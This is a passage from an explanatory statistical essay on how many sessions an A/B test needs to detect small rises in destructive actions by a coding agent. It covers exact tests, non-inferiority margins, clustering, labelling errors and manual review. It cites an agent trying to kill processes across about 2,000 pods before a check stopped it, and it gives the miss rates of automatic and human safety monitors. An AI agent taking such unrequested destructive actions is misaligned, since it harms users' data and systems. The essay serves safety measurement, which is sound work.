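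Experiment software often uses a simpler test, which divides the difference between the two observed rates by its estimated standard error and looks up the result on a bell curve. When events are rare and the arms are equal in size, the E-test uses the same standardised difference. Four events in one arm and none in the other give a standardised difference of 2 and a two-sided p-value of 4.6%, close to the E-test's 4.1%.

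The usual test is tolerable when the arms are equal and the counts are not tiny. In the equal-arm simulations by Gu and colleagues, its false-alarm rate stayed between 4% and 6%. Peña found that at very low expected counts the rate can be well above or below the stated level. If neither arm has any events, the test can't be computed because it divides zero by zero.

Unequal arms cause much worse errors. Suppose the company cautiously sends only 1% of sessions to the new version, and the experiment records ten destructive actions, one of them in the treatment arm. The standard version of the test pools both arms to estimate the standard error and gives a standardised difference of 2.9 and a two-sided p-value of 0.4%, which looks like strong evidence of harm. But if the versions are equally safe, each event has a 1% chance of landing in the treatment arm, so at least one of ten will land there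 9.6% of the time.

The opposite layout can also produce a false alarm. Many companies release a new version to nearly everyone and keep the old one for a small comparison group. Suppose 90% of sessions use the new agent, and all five destructive actions occur there. If the software estimates the standard error from each arm separately instead of pooling them, the standardised difference is √5, or 2.2, and the two-sided p-value is 2.5%. But if the two versions were equally safe, all five events would land in the larger arm 59% of the time. The separate estimate is misleading because it includes no uncertainty for the control arm's zero.

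These errors shrink with larger counts but do not disappear. Gu and colleagues found that in settings equivalent to a control arm four times the size of the treatment arm, the pooled test's one-sided false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 98% of cases, though it was usually below 6%. When the treatment arm was three times the size of the control arm, the test with separate estimates had a false-alarm rate of 6% or more in 74% of cases.

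Fisher's exact test, the standard alternative for small counts, avoids these false alarms. Like the Poisson conditional test, it takes the total number of events as given. With a handful of events among millions of sessions, the two tests give practically the same p-values, so Fisher's test is just as conservative. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) compared the power of Fisher's test with that of two exact tests that do not fix the total, over a 99-by-99 grid of true proportions, and found that the other two did better.

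### The sample-size formula

The tests above apply to results the company already has. To plan an experiment, the company needs to know how many sessions would give the test enough power, and it can estimate this from the variance of two Poisson counts.

Let each arm have n sessions, let p0 be the baseline rate and let d be the absolute rise. The expected counts are np0 in the control arm and n(p0 + d) in the treatment arm, so the expected gap is nd. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and the variances of independent counts add up even when we subtract one count from the other. The variance of the gap is therefore

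np0 + n(p0 + d) = n(2p0 + d)

The test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds z_alpha standard deviations, where z_alpha is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test. In practice it estimates the variance from the total number of events, whose expected value is also n(2p0 + d). For the gap to exceed the threshold with 80% probability, its expected value has to lie a further z_beta = 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold:

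nd = (z_alpha + z_beta) × √(n(2p0 + d))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of sessions per arm:

n = (z_alpha + z_beta)² (2p0 + d)/d²

With the default settings, the squared term is 7.85. Raising the power to 95% increases it to 13.0, so the company would need about two-thirds more sessions.

Gu and colleagues derive the same formula for equal arms, written in terms of the ratio of the rates, and compare it with exact calculations. To detect a doubled rate with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the formula gives 26 expected events in the control arm, and the exact conditional test requires 27. For a one-third increase in the rate, the figures are 179 and 185. The formula underestimates the required number of events by about 3 or 4%, which is much smaller than the company's uncertainty about its baseline.

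Other comparisons find errors of a similar size, in both directions. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson rechecked a published plan for comparing the failure rates of an aircraft component in two fleets. An approximate method had given a total of 2,925 flying hours for 90% power. The exact conditional calculation gave 3,039 hours, and the E-test gave 2,829. *Sample size calculation for poisson endpoint using the exact distribution* (Menon, Massaro and colleagues, 2011) found that its exact method needed 5–10% fewer subjects than a normal approximation when the two rates differed by more than 1.2 units. The two methods agreed more closely for smaller differences.

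Peña reports a much bigger gap in cancer research on mice, where an experimenter counts tumours in a treated and an untreated group. If one group averages one tumour per mouse and the other averages two, the normal approximation requires 18 mice per group for 80% power, while Peña's conditional method requires 28. At 90% power, they require 25 and 37.

Most of that gap comes from the way the method guarantees its power. It finds a total number of events that gives the test about 89% power, then a number of mice that will produce more than that total about 89% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the required 80%. The calculation leaves out the extra power when the total is above the minimum and the alarms that still occur when the total is below it. Gu and colleagues instead added up the power over every possible pair of counts, which is why their exact figure for the doubled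 rate was 27 events and Peña's was 37. The company can use the simple formula for planning, and check the answer exactly if it expects fewer than about two dozen events.

### Why power depends on events

The formula can also give the required number of events. Multiplying n by the combined rate of the two arms, 2p0 + d, gives the expected total. If r is the relative rise, d/p0, then

total events = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × (1 + 2/r)²

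The power of the comparison again depends on the number of events, not the number of sessions. Detecting a doubling takes about 71 events in total, roughly 24 under the old version and 47 under the new one. An experiment that collects them from a few thousand sessions of a dangerous agent has the same power as one that needs tens of millions of sessions of a much safer agent. Sessions without a destructive action add no power themselves, but the company has to run them to find the sessions that contain one.

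*Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) reports simulations that show the same pattern for a related problem, testing whether a continuous measurement, such as a person's income, is associated with a rare event. With 50 events, two standard correlation tests had a power of only 50–60%, and raising the total sample to 20,000 observations did not improve it. With 500 events in a sample of 20,000, the power reached 100%.

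Huang and colleagues proved that when events are rare, the precision of a broad class of tests depends on the number of events, although they did not compare the two arms of an experiment. They also showed that an analyst can discard most of the non-events. With 100,000 observations, keeping every event and about 2,000 non-events gave nearly the same power as using the full data. A company investigating which kinds of session lead to destructive actions could likewise avoid analyzing most of the harmless sessions. It would still need the same amount of live traffic, because it would have to run all the sessions to find the harmful ones.

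The extra events from a higher baseline do not make a fixed absolute rise easier to detect. At a baseline of 535 per million, detecting a rise of one per million would take about nine million events.

Without a baseline, the company cannot choose a number of sessions that guarantees the power it wants to detect a given ratio of rates. Peña points out that this is impossible in principle, because if the baseline is close enough to zero, any fixed sample will contain almost no events and the power will fall to the false-alarm rate. Birnbaum and Lehmann suggested sampling until a planned number of events has occurred. Peña considered this impractical for mice, which take weeks to observe, but a company with continuous traffic could do it. Stopping at 71 events would give it about 80% power to detect a doubling of the rate at any baseline. It would give the same power to detect a rise of one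 per million only if the baseline were about one per million.

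## How many sessions a one-in-a-million rise requires

The table applies the sample-size formula to a rise of one per million at several baselines. The zero-baseline row uses an exact calculation instead.

| Baseline per million | Sessions per arm | Expected events, old and new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 million | 0 and 8 |
| 1 | 23.5 million | 24 and 47 |
| 10 | 165 million | 1,648 and 1,813 |
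| 100 | 1.58 billion | 157,800 and 159,300 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 billion | 15.71 million and 15.72 million |

In the row for ten per million, p0 is 0.00001 and d is 0.000001, so 2p0 + d is 0.000021 and d² is 10⁻¹². Dividing the first by the second gives 21 million. Multiplying by 7.85, the factor for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, gives 165 million sessions per arm.

With that many sessions, the company expects 165 more destructive actions in the treatment arm than in the control arm. The standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the 3,461 expected events, or about 59. The test raises an alarm when the gap reaches 1.96 standard deviations, or 115 events. The expected gap is 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, so the observed gap exceeds the threshold 80% of the time.

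Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) of Apple give the same formula for yes-or-no outcomes in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. They also point out that with these settings, an observed difference is significant if it is at least about 70% of the rise the test was designed to detect. In the example, that is a rise of 0.7 per million.

Once the baseline is much larger than the rise, the required number of sessions is close to 15.7 × p0/d², so a baseline ten times as high requires about ten times as many sessions. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a rule of thumb that the number of extra events has to reach about four times the square root of the background count. In a population with 50,000 deaths in a normal period, it would take about 895 more deaths to show a change. In the last row of the table, the background count is 15.7 million, so the rule requires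 nearly 16,000 extra events.

A larger rise takes far fewer sessions to detect. At a baseline of 100 per million, detecting a rise of ten per million takes 16.5 million sessions per arm, about 1% of the number needed for a rise of one per million.

A company that underestimates its baseline can end up with a test that will probably miss the rise. Suppose it assumes one event per million sessions and runs 23.5 million sessions per arm. The test's power to detect the rise is 18% if the real baseline is ten per million, and about 5% if it is 100 per million. At the doubtful 535 per million from Tang and colleagues' data, the company would need 8.4 billion sessions per arm.

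Researchers in other fields have ruled out studies that needed far smaller samples. *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems*, a plan for a study of electronic prescribing, estimated that detecting a 20–40% fall in adverse events with 80% power would take between 16,556 and 71,988 cases. Because someone would have had to observe care directly or review the case notes, it called an adequately powered study impossible, "or at least ruinously expensive". A software company can label sessions automatically, so a test with tens of millions of sessions is conceivable, but one with billions is much less so, even for a very popular product.

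### A baseline of zero

If the old version never causes a destructive action, every event falls in the treatment arm. The conditional test from the previous section then needs at least six events to reach significance at the 5% level if it is two-sided, or five if it is one-sided. The company therefore needs enough sessions to give the new version an 80% chance of producing at least that many events.

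The two-sided test needs at least six events, and a Poisson count has an 80% chance of reaching six when the expected count is 7.9. At one event per million sessions, that requires 7.9 million sessions per arm. The one-sided test needs at least five events, which requires 6.7 million sessions per arm for the same 80% chance. The E-test needs only four events when two-sided and three when one-sided, which lowers the requirements to 5.5 million and 4.3 million sessions per arm.

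Shortcut formulas can be badly wrong here. The formula's 7.85 million sessions happens to be almost exactly right for the two-sided conditional test, but its one-sided answer of 6.2 million is too low. Columbia University also gives a rule based on the square roots of the two rates, which works well for larger counts. With a zero baseline, it gives only four million sessions per arm. At that size, the expected number of events is four, and the two-sided conditional test would detect the rise 21% of the time and the E-test 57%.

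All of these figures exceed the three million sessions without an event needed to put an upper bound of one per million on a single rate. Comparing two rates takes more sessions because it requires several events instead of none, and a control arm of the same size. The two-sided conditional test needs 15.8 million sessions in total, more than five times the number needed for the single-rate bound.

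Many of the extra sessions are needed because the company doesn't know that the baseline rate is zero. Suppose the old version has no permission to delete anything, so its deletion rate must be zero. A single unrequested deletion by the new version then proves that the rate has risen, and no control arm is needed. If the new version makes such deletions in one in a million sessions, the company has an 80% chance of seeing at least one after 1.6 million sessions and a 95% chance after three million. But if the old version could have deleted data and just hasn't been observed doing so, one deletion by the new version doesn't prove that the rate has risen.

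### Doublings and smaller relative rises

A company may care more about whether damage has doubled than whether it has risen by one per million. Setting d = p0 in the formula gives 23.5/p0 sessions per arm, which yields the 24 control and 47 treatment events expected in the previous section. The exact conditional test needs slightly more events, about 25 and 50.

| Relative rise | Expected events, old and new version | Sessions per arm at one per million | Sessions per arm at 100 per million |
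|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,648 and 1,813 | 1.65 billion | 16.5 million |
| 50% | 78 and 118 | 78 million | 785,000 |
| 100% | 24 and 47 | 23.5 million | 235,000 |
| 200% | 8 and 24 | 7.8 million | 78,000 |

A higher baseline makes a given relative rise easier to detect but a given absolute rise harder. At a baseline of 535 incidents per million sessions, the company could detect a doubling with 44,000 sessions per arm, but a doubling means 535 extra incidents per million sessions. A test of that size would almost certainly miss a rise of one per million.

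Other methods give similar event counts. Columbia University calculates that detecting a tripled risk takes about 8 events in the unexposed group and 24 in the exposed group. In *The Low Base Rate Problem*, Miller (2014) shows that detecting a 10% relative rise takes 1,567 people per arm at a baseline of 50%, 157,697 at 1% and 1,591,535 at 0.1%. The last figure implies about 1,590 events in the control arm, within 4% of the table's 1,648.

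Software that tests the percentage change directly may require a larger sample. Zhou and colleagues show that such a test needs 10.5% more data for a 10% rise and 22% more for a 20% rise, because it divides by the control arm's rate, which is uncertain. Their formula gives two and a half times as many sessions for a doubling. The company can avoid this increase by using the tests in the previous section, which don't divide by the control rate. They check the same hypothesis, since "no absolute rise" and "no relative rise" are equivalent.

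### Whether 5% and 80% suit serious harm

One objection to all these numbers is that they assume a conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 20% chance of missing an effect. Lakens and Maier (2025) write in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, a guide to their software for choosing error rates, that there is "no special reason" for these values. The combination goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as four times as serious as a miss. The statistician Jerzy Neyman had already advised in 1957 that the significance level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019).

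Cohen's weighting treats a false alarm as more serious than a miss, which seems wrong for the coding agent, where a miss does more damage. The table shows how other choices change the sample size at a baseline of one per million.

| False-alarm rate | Power | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, two-sided | 80% | 23.5 million |
| 5%, one-sided | 80% | 18.5 million |
| 20%, one-sided | 95% | 18.5 million |
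| 5%, one-sided | 95% | 32.5 million |
| 5%, two-sided | 95% | 39.0 million |

A one-sided test is reasonable if the company would act only on a rise. It needs a fifth fewer sessions than a two-sided test at the same 5% significance level, but it doubles the chance of a false alarm about harm.

The company can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% and power from 80% to 95% without adding sessions. The formula depends on the sum of two numbers, one set by the false-alarm rate and one by the chance of a miss, so swapping the two error rates doesn't change the number of sessions required. The new test is four times as likely to raise a false alarm and a quarter as likely to miss a rise of one per million.

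Lakens and Maier offer a way to choose between such pairs. The experimenter states how serious each type of error is and how likely a real effect seems, and the software finds the pair of error rates that minimizes the expected harm from errors. In their example, a study has 64 people in each of two groups, both types of error are equally serious, and there is a 50% chance of a real effect. The best false-alarm rate is then 10%, which would produce an average of 222 wrong conclusions across 2,000 such studies, compared with 250 at the usual 5%.

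The same reasoning applies to a one-sided test with 18.5 million sessions per arm, if a rise of one per million is as likely as no rise:

- If both errors are equally costly, the best choice is about 11% false alarms and 11% misses.
- If a miss costs four times as much, it is 25% false alarms and 4% misses.
- If a miss costs 100 times as much, it is 73% false alarms and 0.1% misses.

With the last set of costs, the company would release the new version only if it had caused noticeably less damage than the old one during the test. This is a reason not to release it on this evidence. If the company thinks misses are that costly, it would do better to run a bigger experiment or make the agent safer than to loosen the threshold.

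Loose thresholds are also hard to sustain across a large programme. If Microsoft applied a 20% false-alarm rate to 100,000 harmless changes a year, it would have 20,000 false alarms. A company can tolerate that rate for a few risky releases, particularly if an alarm leads to an investigation rather than automatic cancellation. With about 70 destructive actions in total, engineers could read the record of each one and check whether a missing confirmation contributed.

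Raising the power while keeping the 5% threshold creates a different problem. *Justify Your Alpha*, an article on the same two approaches, explains that in a very powerful test, a barely significant result can be more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. With a two-sided 5% threshold and 99% power, a result right at the threshold is about 2.2 times as likely if the versions are equally safe as if the new one adds one event per million. A smaller rise fits such a result better than either of these possibilities, so the company should report the estimated rise and its confidence interval alongside the verdict.

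Spotify, in the guide to its experimentation software, suggests accepting a higher false-alarm rate or lower power when an experiment has too few users. Its example of the risk from low power is failing to release a beneficial change. When the outcome is destructive actions, low power raises the risk of releasing a harmful one, so only the higher false-alarm rate suits the coding agent.

### Ruling out a rise

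A test for a rise assumes that the versions are equally safe, and a company with little data will usually find no evidence against that. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by a stated amount, and the company has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. The stated amount, called the rule-out margin, is the largest rise the company would accept. The new version passes if the upper confidence limit on the rise is below the margin.

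The formula changes slightly. If the versions are in fact equally safe, the variance of the gap depends on 2p0 alone, and with m for the margin the number of sessions per arm is

n = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × 2p0/m²

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the squared term is 6.18. At a baseline of one per million, the company needs 12.4 million sessions per arm to rule out a rise of one per million. Detecting a rise of that size with the same error rates takes 18.5 million per arm, because the extra events in the treatment arm add to the variance. At a baseline of ten per million, the two sample sizes differ by only about 5%, with 124 million sessions per arm to rule out the same rise and 130 million to detect it.

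The estimate of 12.4 million sessions per arm is somewhat low because each arm would have only about 12 expected events. With that many sessions, a version that really adds one event per million would pass about 6% of the time instead of 5%. The score test, a more careful method, estimates the variance as if the rise equalled the margin and requires about 14 million sessions per arm.

The calculation also assumes that the new version causes no extra harm. If it adds half an event per million sessions, a company that wants an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of one per million needs 62 million sessions per arm, five times as many. A test of practical size would probably fail to rule out that increase, even though the version is within the margin.

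An experiment can also end without detecting a rise or ruling one out. Suppose each arm has 23.5 million sessions, with 24 destructive actions under the old version and 36 under the new one. The two-sided p-value is 12%, so the rise is not significant. The estimated rise is 0.5 per million, and its one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.05 per million, just above the margin of one per million. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be accurate but would omit that the data are compatible with a rise of one per million.

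*Harm, benefit and costs associated with low-dose glucocorticoids*, a clinical trial protocol, shows how to plan for a non-significant result. The trial compared a steroid with a placebo in elderly patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Its planners expected 80% power to detect an increase from 20% to 27% in the share of patients with an adverse event. They also stated that with an observed increase of 3 percentage points, which would not be significant, the real increase could still be as large as 6 points.

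Spotify uses both kinds of test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's rules for deciding whether to release a change. A "guardrail" metric has to pass a non-inferiority test, and the experimenters choose a sample large enough that an unchanged metric will probably pass. A "deterioration" metric triggers an alarm only if it gets significantly worse, and the power analysis uses no effect size for it. In the paper's example, podcast listening is a guardrail metric, while the share of users with a crash is only a deterioration metric. A change that increases crashes could therefore pass the deterioration test because the experiment was too small to detect the increase.

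If the company treats destructive actions as a guardrail and tracks several kinds separately, the new version has to pass every test. Schultzberg and colleagues show that each test then needs more power, but not a stricter significance level. With five independent kinds of damage and 80% power for each, a version that causes no additional damage would pass all five tests only 33% of the time. Dividing the 20% chance of failure equally among the five tests means each needs 96% power. At a baseline and margin of one per million for each kind, raising the power from 80% to 96% increases the required sample from 12.4 million to 23 million sessions per arm.

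### Choosing the rule-out margin

The number of sessions required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The table uses the one-sided 5% test with 80% power and assumes that the versions are equally safe. The second column shows how many extra incidents a rise equal to the margin would cause each year in a product with one billion sessions a year.

| Margin per million | Extra incidents a year | Sessions per arm at ten per million | Sessions per arm at 100 per million |
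|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 495 million | 4.9 billion |
| 1 | 1,000 | 124 million | 1.24 billion |
| 2 | 2,000 | 31 million | 309 million |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4.9 million | 49 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.2 million | 12.4 million |

A company that wants to finish its test quickly therefore has a strong incentive to choose a wide margin. Widening the margin from one to ten per million turns an impractical experiment into a modest one, but it also permits ten times as much extra harm.

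In principle, the margin should come from an estimate of costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a destructive action costs the people affected $10,000 on average, and that removing confirmations saves ten seconds of a developer's time per session, at $50 an hour. Over a billion sessions, the time saved is worth about $139 million, which equals the damage from 13,900 incidents, so the company could accept a rise of almost 14 per million. At a baseline of 100 per million, using that margin instead of one per million would cut the experiment from 1.24 billion sessions per arm to 6.4 million.

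The result is easy to manipulate because it is proportional to the assumed loss per incident. The average loss is hard to estimate when most incidents require an hour of rework but a few, such as the PocketOS deletion, shut down a business for more than a day. The calculation also combines gains and losses that fall on different people: millions of developers each save a few seconds, while a few thousand, who may not have agreed to the exchange, lose their data.

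Medicine has more experience with such decisions. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, says that a safety margin needs a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk. When evidence is sparse, it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, and it strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial. It also rejects justifying a wider margin at the planning stage by a new treatment's assumed advantages, which should instead count in the overall decision once the trial has demonstrated them. By that standard, the company could not use the new agent's expected time savings to justify a wider margin.

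Regulators sometimes set the size of the increase that a trial must rule out. In 2007, an analysis of earlier trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Turner (2020) describes the regulatory response in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry*. From 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in serious cardiovascular events before approval. If the results still allowed an increase of 30% or more, the maker would very likely have to run a further trial after approval to rule that out.

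Because these margins are ratios, the number of events needed does not depend on the baseline rate. For equal groups, the total is approximately 4 × (z_alpha + z_beta)² divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the ratio. With a two-sided 95% interval and 90% power, ruling out an 80% increase takes 122 events and ruling out a 30% increase takes 611.

The coding-agent company could plan for a relative increase without knowing its baseline, but a relative margin would not cap the number of extra incidents. A 30% margin allows 0.3 extra incidents per million sessions if the baseline is one per million, and about 160 if the baseline is 535 per million.

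Meeting the diabetes margins took many participants. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counted 17 trials, completed or under way, with more than 140,000 participants. Turner reports that none of the trials up to March 2020 found an increased cardiovascular risk, and some found that the drugs protected patients. The earlier paper does report that one trial found more hospital admissions for heart failure. By the time the agency moved to withdraw its 2008 guidance in 2020, it had concluded that the original worry about rosiglitazone and heart attacks was largely unfounded. The replacement draft asked for a minimum amount of patient experience with each drug, including at least 4,000 participant-years. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft no longer recommended that every company rule out a specific degree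 of risk.

The large trials of drugs that proved safe can be seen as wasteful, or as necessary to find out that the drugs were safe. The agency set the margins, and the companies had to find enough patients. If the coding-agent company sets its own margin, it can instead choose one that its existing traffic is large enough to test. It would be better for people who do not gain from the launch to set the margin, with advice from users who would bear the losses, and for the company to publish it before the test begins.

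The traffic may still be too small. When a drug trial cannot feasibly rule out a meaningful loss of benefit, the European Medicines Agency says it is not good practice to define an "arbitrary achievable margin". The sponsor should instead acknowledge that it cannot show what it set out to show. A company with a baseline of 100 incidents per million sessions and 25 million sessions to split between two arms can rule out a rise of ten per million. It should report that result and say plainly that a rise of one per million, or 1,000 extra incidents a year, remains possible.

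## Events that cluster or are mislabelled

Detecting a rise from one to two destructive actions per million takes 23.5 million sessions per arm if sessions are independent and the company labels every session correctly. But sessions come in groups that share a user, a project and a set of permissions, and every labeller makes mistakes. Clustering could double the number of sessions needed or raise it tenfold. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand, excellent in most applications, raises the original 23.5 million more than 600-fold.

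### Sessions from the same user

Experiment software usually assigns each user, rather than each session, to an arm, because an agent that asked for confirmation in the morning but not in the afternoon would confuse people. If a user's agent has access to a live database that it shouldn't have, then after one destructive action another is more likely, and both count against the same arm.

Suppose each user has m sessions, and r is the correlation between any two of them. If the sessions were independent, the variance of the user's count would be m times the variance of a single session. The correlation adds a term for every pair of sessions, which multiplies the variance, and therefore the required sample, by the design effect:

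1 + (m − 1)r

The quantity r equals the probability that two sessions from the same user both contain a destructive action, minus p², all divided by p(1 − p). When p is tiny, r is almost exactly the probability that another session from the same user is affected, given that one is. The term (m − 1)r is then the expected number of further affected sessions from a user who has had one.

With 20 sessions per user and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the required sample from 23.5 million sessions per arm to about 46 million. If r is 0.5, the required sample is 247 million sessions per arm. Nobody appears to have published a value of r for destructive actions.

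When some people use the product far more than others, setting m to the average number of sessions per user understates the design effect. m should instead be the sum of the squared session counts divided by the sum of the counts. If 90% of users have 10 sessions and 10% have 110, the average is still 20, but m is 65. With r = 0.05, the design effect is 4.2 and the test needs 99 million sessions per arm.

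Running the test for longer also raises m, so it helps less than adding users. If each user has 40 sessions instead of 20, the company collects twice as many sessions but only about a third more information. However long the test lasts, a user never provides more information than 1/r independent sessions, or 20 in this example.

Zhou and colleagues allow for clustering without estimating r. They treat each user as one observation with two numbers, the count of sessions and the count of affected sessions, and calculate the variance between users from past data. The past data must cover the same length of time as the planned test. In one of their real cases, the standard formula gave a test length of one week, but the test needed four. For an outcome as rare as destructive actions, few users in the past data would have two affected sessions, so the variance estimate would be rough.

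Ignoring the clustering also causes more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues simulated a common outcome and found that a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate raised a false alarm 11.4% of the time when users averaged five sessions, and 26% when they averaged 20. For the coding agent, a design effect of 1.95 would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 16%.

A simpler approach is to count affected users instead of affected sessions, so that someone who loses data five times adds one to the count. Users are much closer to independent than sessions, and the small-count tests apply directly to user counts. Counting users is less sensitive if the new version mainly does more damage to people whom the old version already harmed.

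### Overdispersion and shared faults

A count is overdispersed when its variance exceeds its mean, which the Poisson distribution does not allow. The usual model lets the rate differ between users. If a user's expected count averages μ and varies between users with variance αμ², the observed count has both the Poisson variance and the variance between users:

variance = μ + αμ²

If the users' rates follow a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. Since μ = mp, the variance is the mean multiplied by 1 + αmp, and this factor is almost the same as the design effect with r = αp.

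At one event per million sessions, r = 0.05 means that α is 50,000, so the risk is extremely concentrated. This would happen if one user in 50,000 had a 5% chance of a destructive action in every session and nobody else had any risk. Counting affected users works well in that case. If the new version doubles the number of such users, the company needs about 37 million sessions per arm, compared with 46 million when it counts sessions.

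Some faults affect many users at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) before an automatic check stopped it. Recording only whether each session had a harmful event would count that as one event. This method does not group events when a single cause affects many sessions, such as when a vendor updates a command-line tool and a routine cleanup command starts deleting more than before.

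If such a fault affects both versions equally, random assignment splits the affected users between the arms by chance, and a test that counts users keeps its false-alarm rate. A fault that only the new version can trigger is a bigger problem. Suppose it occurs in one week out of 100 and causes 1,000 incidents, in an arm with 10 million sessions a week. The long-run rate is one incident per million sessions, but a two-week test would record no incidents 98% of the time. If incidents were independent, 20 million sessions without one would rule out that rate with near certainty. More traffic in the same two weeks would not help, because the chance of observing this kind of fault depends on the number of weeks.

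The underlying rate can also change for all users at once. If it typically moves by 10% from month to month, an expected count of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 105, compared with 32 if the rate were constant. Most of this extra variation cancels in an A/B test because both arms run in the same month, but it would distort a comparison between last month's old version and this month's new one.

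Pinterest, the image-sharing service, estimates daily how often users view content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the day-to-day movement in these estimates than sampling error does. The team therefore checks the smallest change it can detect against past fluctuations instead of relying on the formula.

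### What labelling errors do to the count

Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. The sensitivity, s, is the share of sessions with a destructive action that it flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. If the true rate is p, the recorded rate is

sp + f(1 − p)

When p is tiny, the recorded rate is almost exactly sp + f. If both arms have the same s and f, subtracting one recorded rate from the other cancels the false positives, and a true rise of d becomes a recorded rise of (s − f)d, or about sd.

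The false positives still add to the variance. At a baseline of one event per million sessions, a false-positive rate of 0.01% adds about 100 false flags per million sessions to each arm. To detect a doubling of the true rate, the company then has to detect a rise from 101 to 102 flags per million, which takes about as many sessions as detecting a rise of one per million from a true baseline of 100. The table assumes that the labeller misses no harmful events.

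| False-positive rate | Recorded rates per million, old and new | Sessions per arm | Share of flags in the treatment arm that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 23.5 million | 100% |
| One per million | 2 and 3 | 39 million | 67% |
| 0.001% | 11 and 12 | 181 million | 17% |
| 0.01% | 101 and 102 | 1.6 billion | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,001 and 1,002 | 15.7 billion | 0.2% |

Missed events increase the required sample size much less than false positives do. With no false positives, a labeller that finds 80% of destructive actions raises the requirement from 23.5 million to 29 million sessions per arm. When false positives dominate, the requirement grows with 1/s² instead of 1/s, where s is the labeller's sensitivity. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the same labeller therefore needs 2.5 billion sessions per arm, compared with 1.6 billion for one that finds every destructive action. Dobi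 and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Pinterest's rarer categories. They write the instructions for their labelling model to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

All of this assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rate in both arms. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% for the old version and 0.101% for the new one, this difference alone produces a recorded rise of ten per million, ten times the rise the company is looking for. Adding more sessions would not remove this error, but it would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

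The coding-agent test is especially prone to this problem because the new version requires fewer confirmations. A labeller has to decide whether the user requested a deletion, and a confirmation is the clearest evidence that they did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Sessions from the two versions would contain different evidence of consent, so the same labeller could easily label them differently.

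### Checking the flags by hand

The company can have people check every session the labeller flags. With 23.5 million sessions in each of two arms and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would check about 47,000 false flags and about 70 real ones. If they make no mistakes, they remove all the false flags, and the required sample size falls from 15.7 billion sessions per arm back to 23.5 million.

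There is no good published figure for how long such a check takes. Software companies do a comparable job when they investigate warnings from programs that scan code for bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which studied an industrial setting, puts the time at about 20 minutes per warning, over several rounds of review. At that pace, checking 47,000 flags would take 15,700 hours, or nearly nine people working full time for a year. That is expensive but feasible, whereas collecting 15.7 billion sessions per arm probably isn't.

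Review time rises in proportion to the false-positive rate. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include an action that the automatic check blocked, according to Anthropic. Many of those blocks may be correct, and a tool built to stop risky actions will flag more sessions than a tool built to count damage. But if a labeller flagged 10% of the company's 47 million sessions, reviewers would need almost 1.6 million hours to check the 4.7 million flags.

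A second model can reduce the number of flagged cases that people have to review. In Anthropic's system, a fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged ones brings that down to 0.4%. The second check also discards some real cases, so the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of 47,000 false flags, they add 470 false events to 70 real ones. The false-positive rate is then ten per million, and the test needs 181 million sessions per arm. To lower that rate to one per million, reviewers would have to wrongly confirm no more than one false flag in 1,000.

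People often disagree about what an agent did wrong. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), annotators who rated agents' behaviour from 0 to 5 had an average agreement score of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers was more accurate than a single reviewer. It is easier to establish whether a file has disappeared than whether behaviour was unethical, but reviewers still have to judge whether the user wanted the file deleted.

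Reviewers can also miss harmful cases because their attention lapses. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A dedicated reviewer should do better, since the testers were busy with other work. But only about one in 670 flags would be real for the company running the A/B test, so its reviewers would also spend nearly all their time dismissing harmless cases. The reviewers should not know which version produced a session, and the company could plant known harmful cases among the flags to measure how many they miss.

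### Missed events and sampled review

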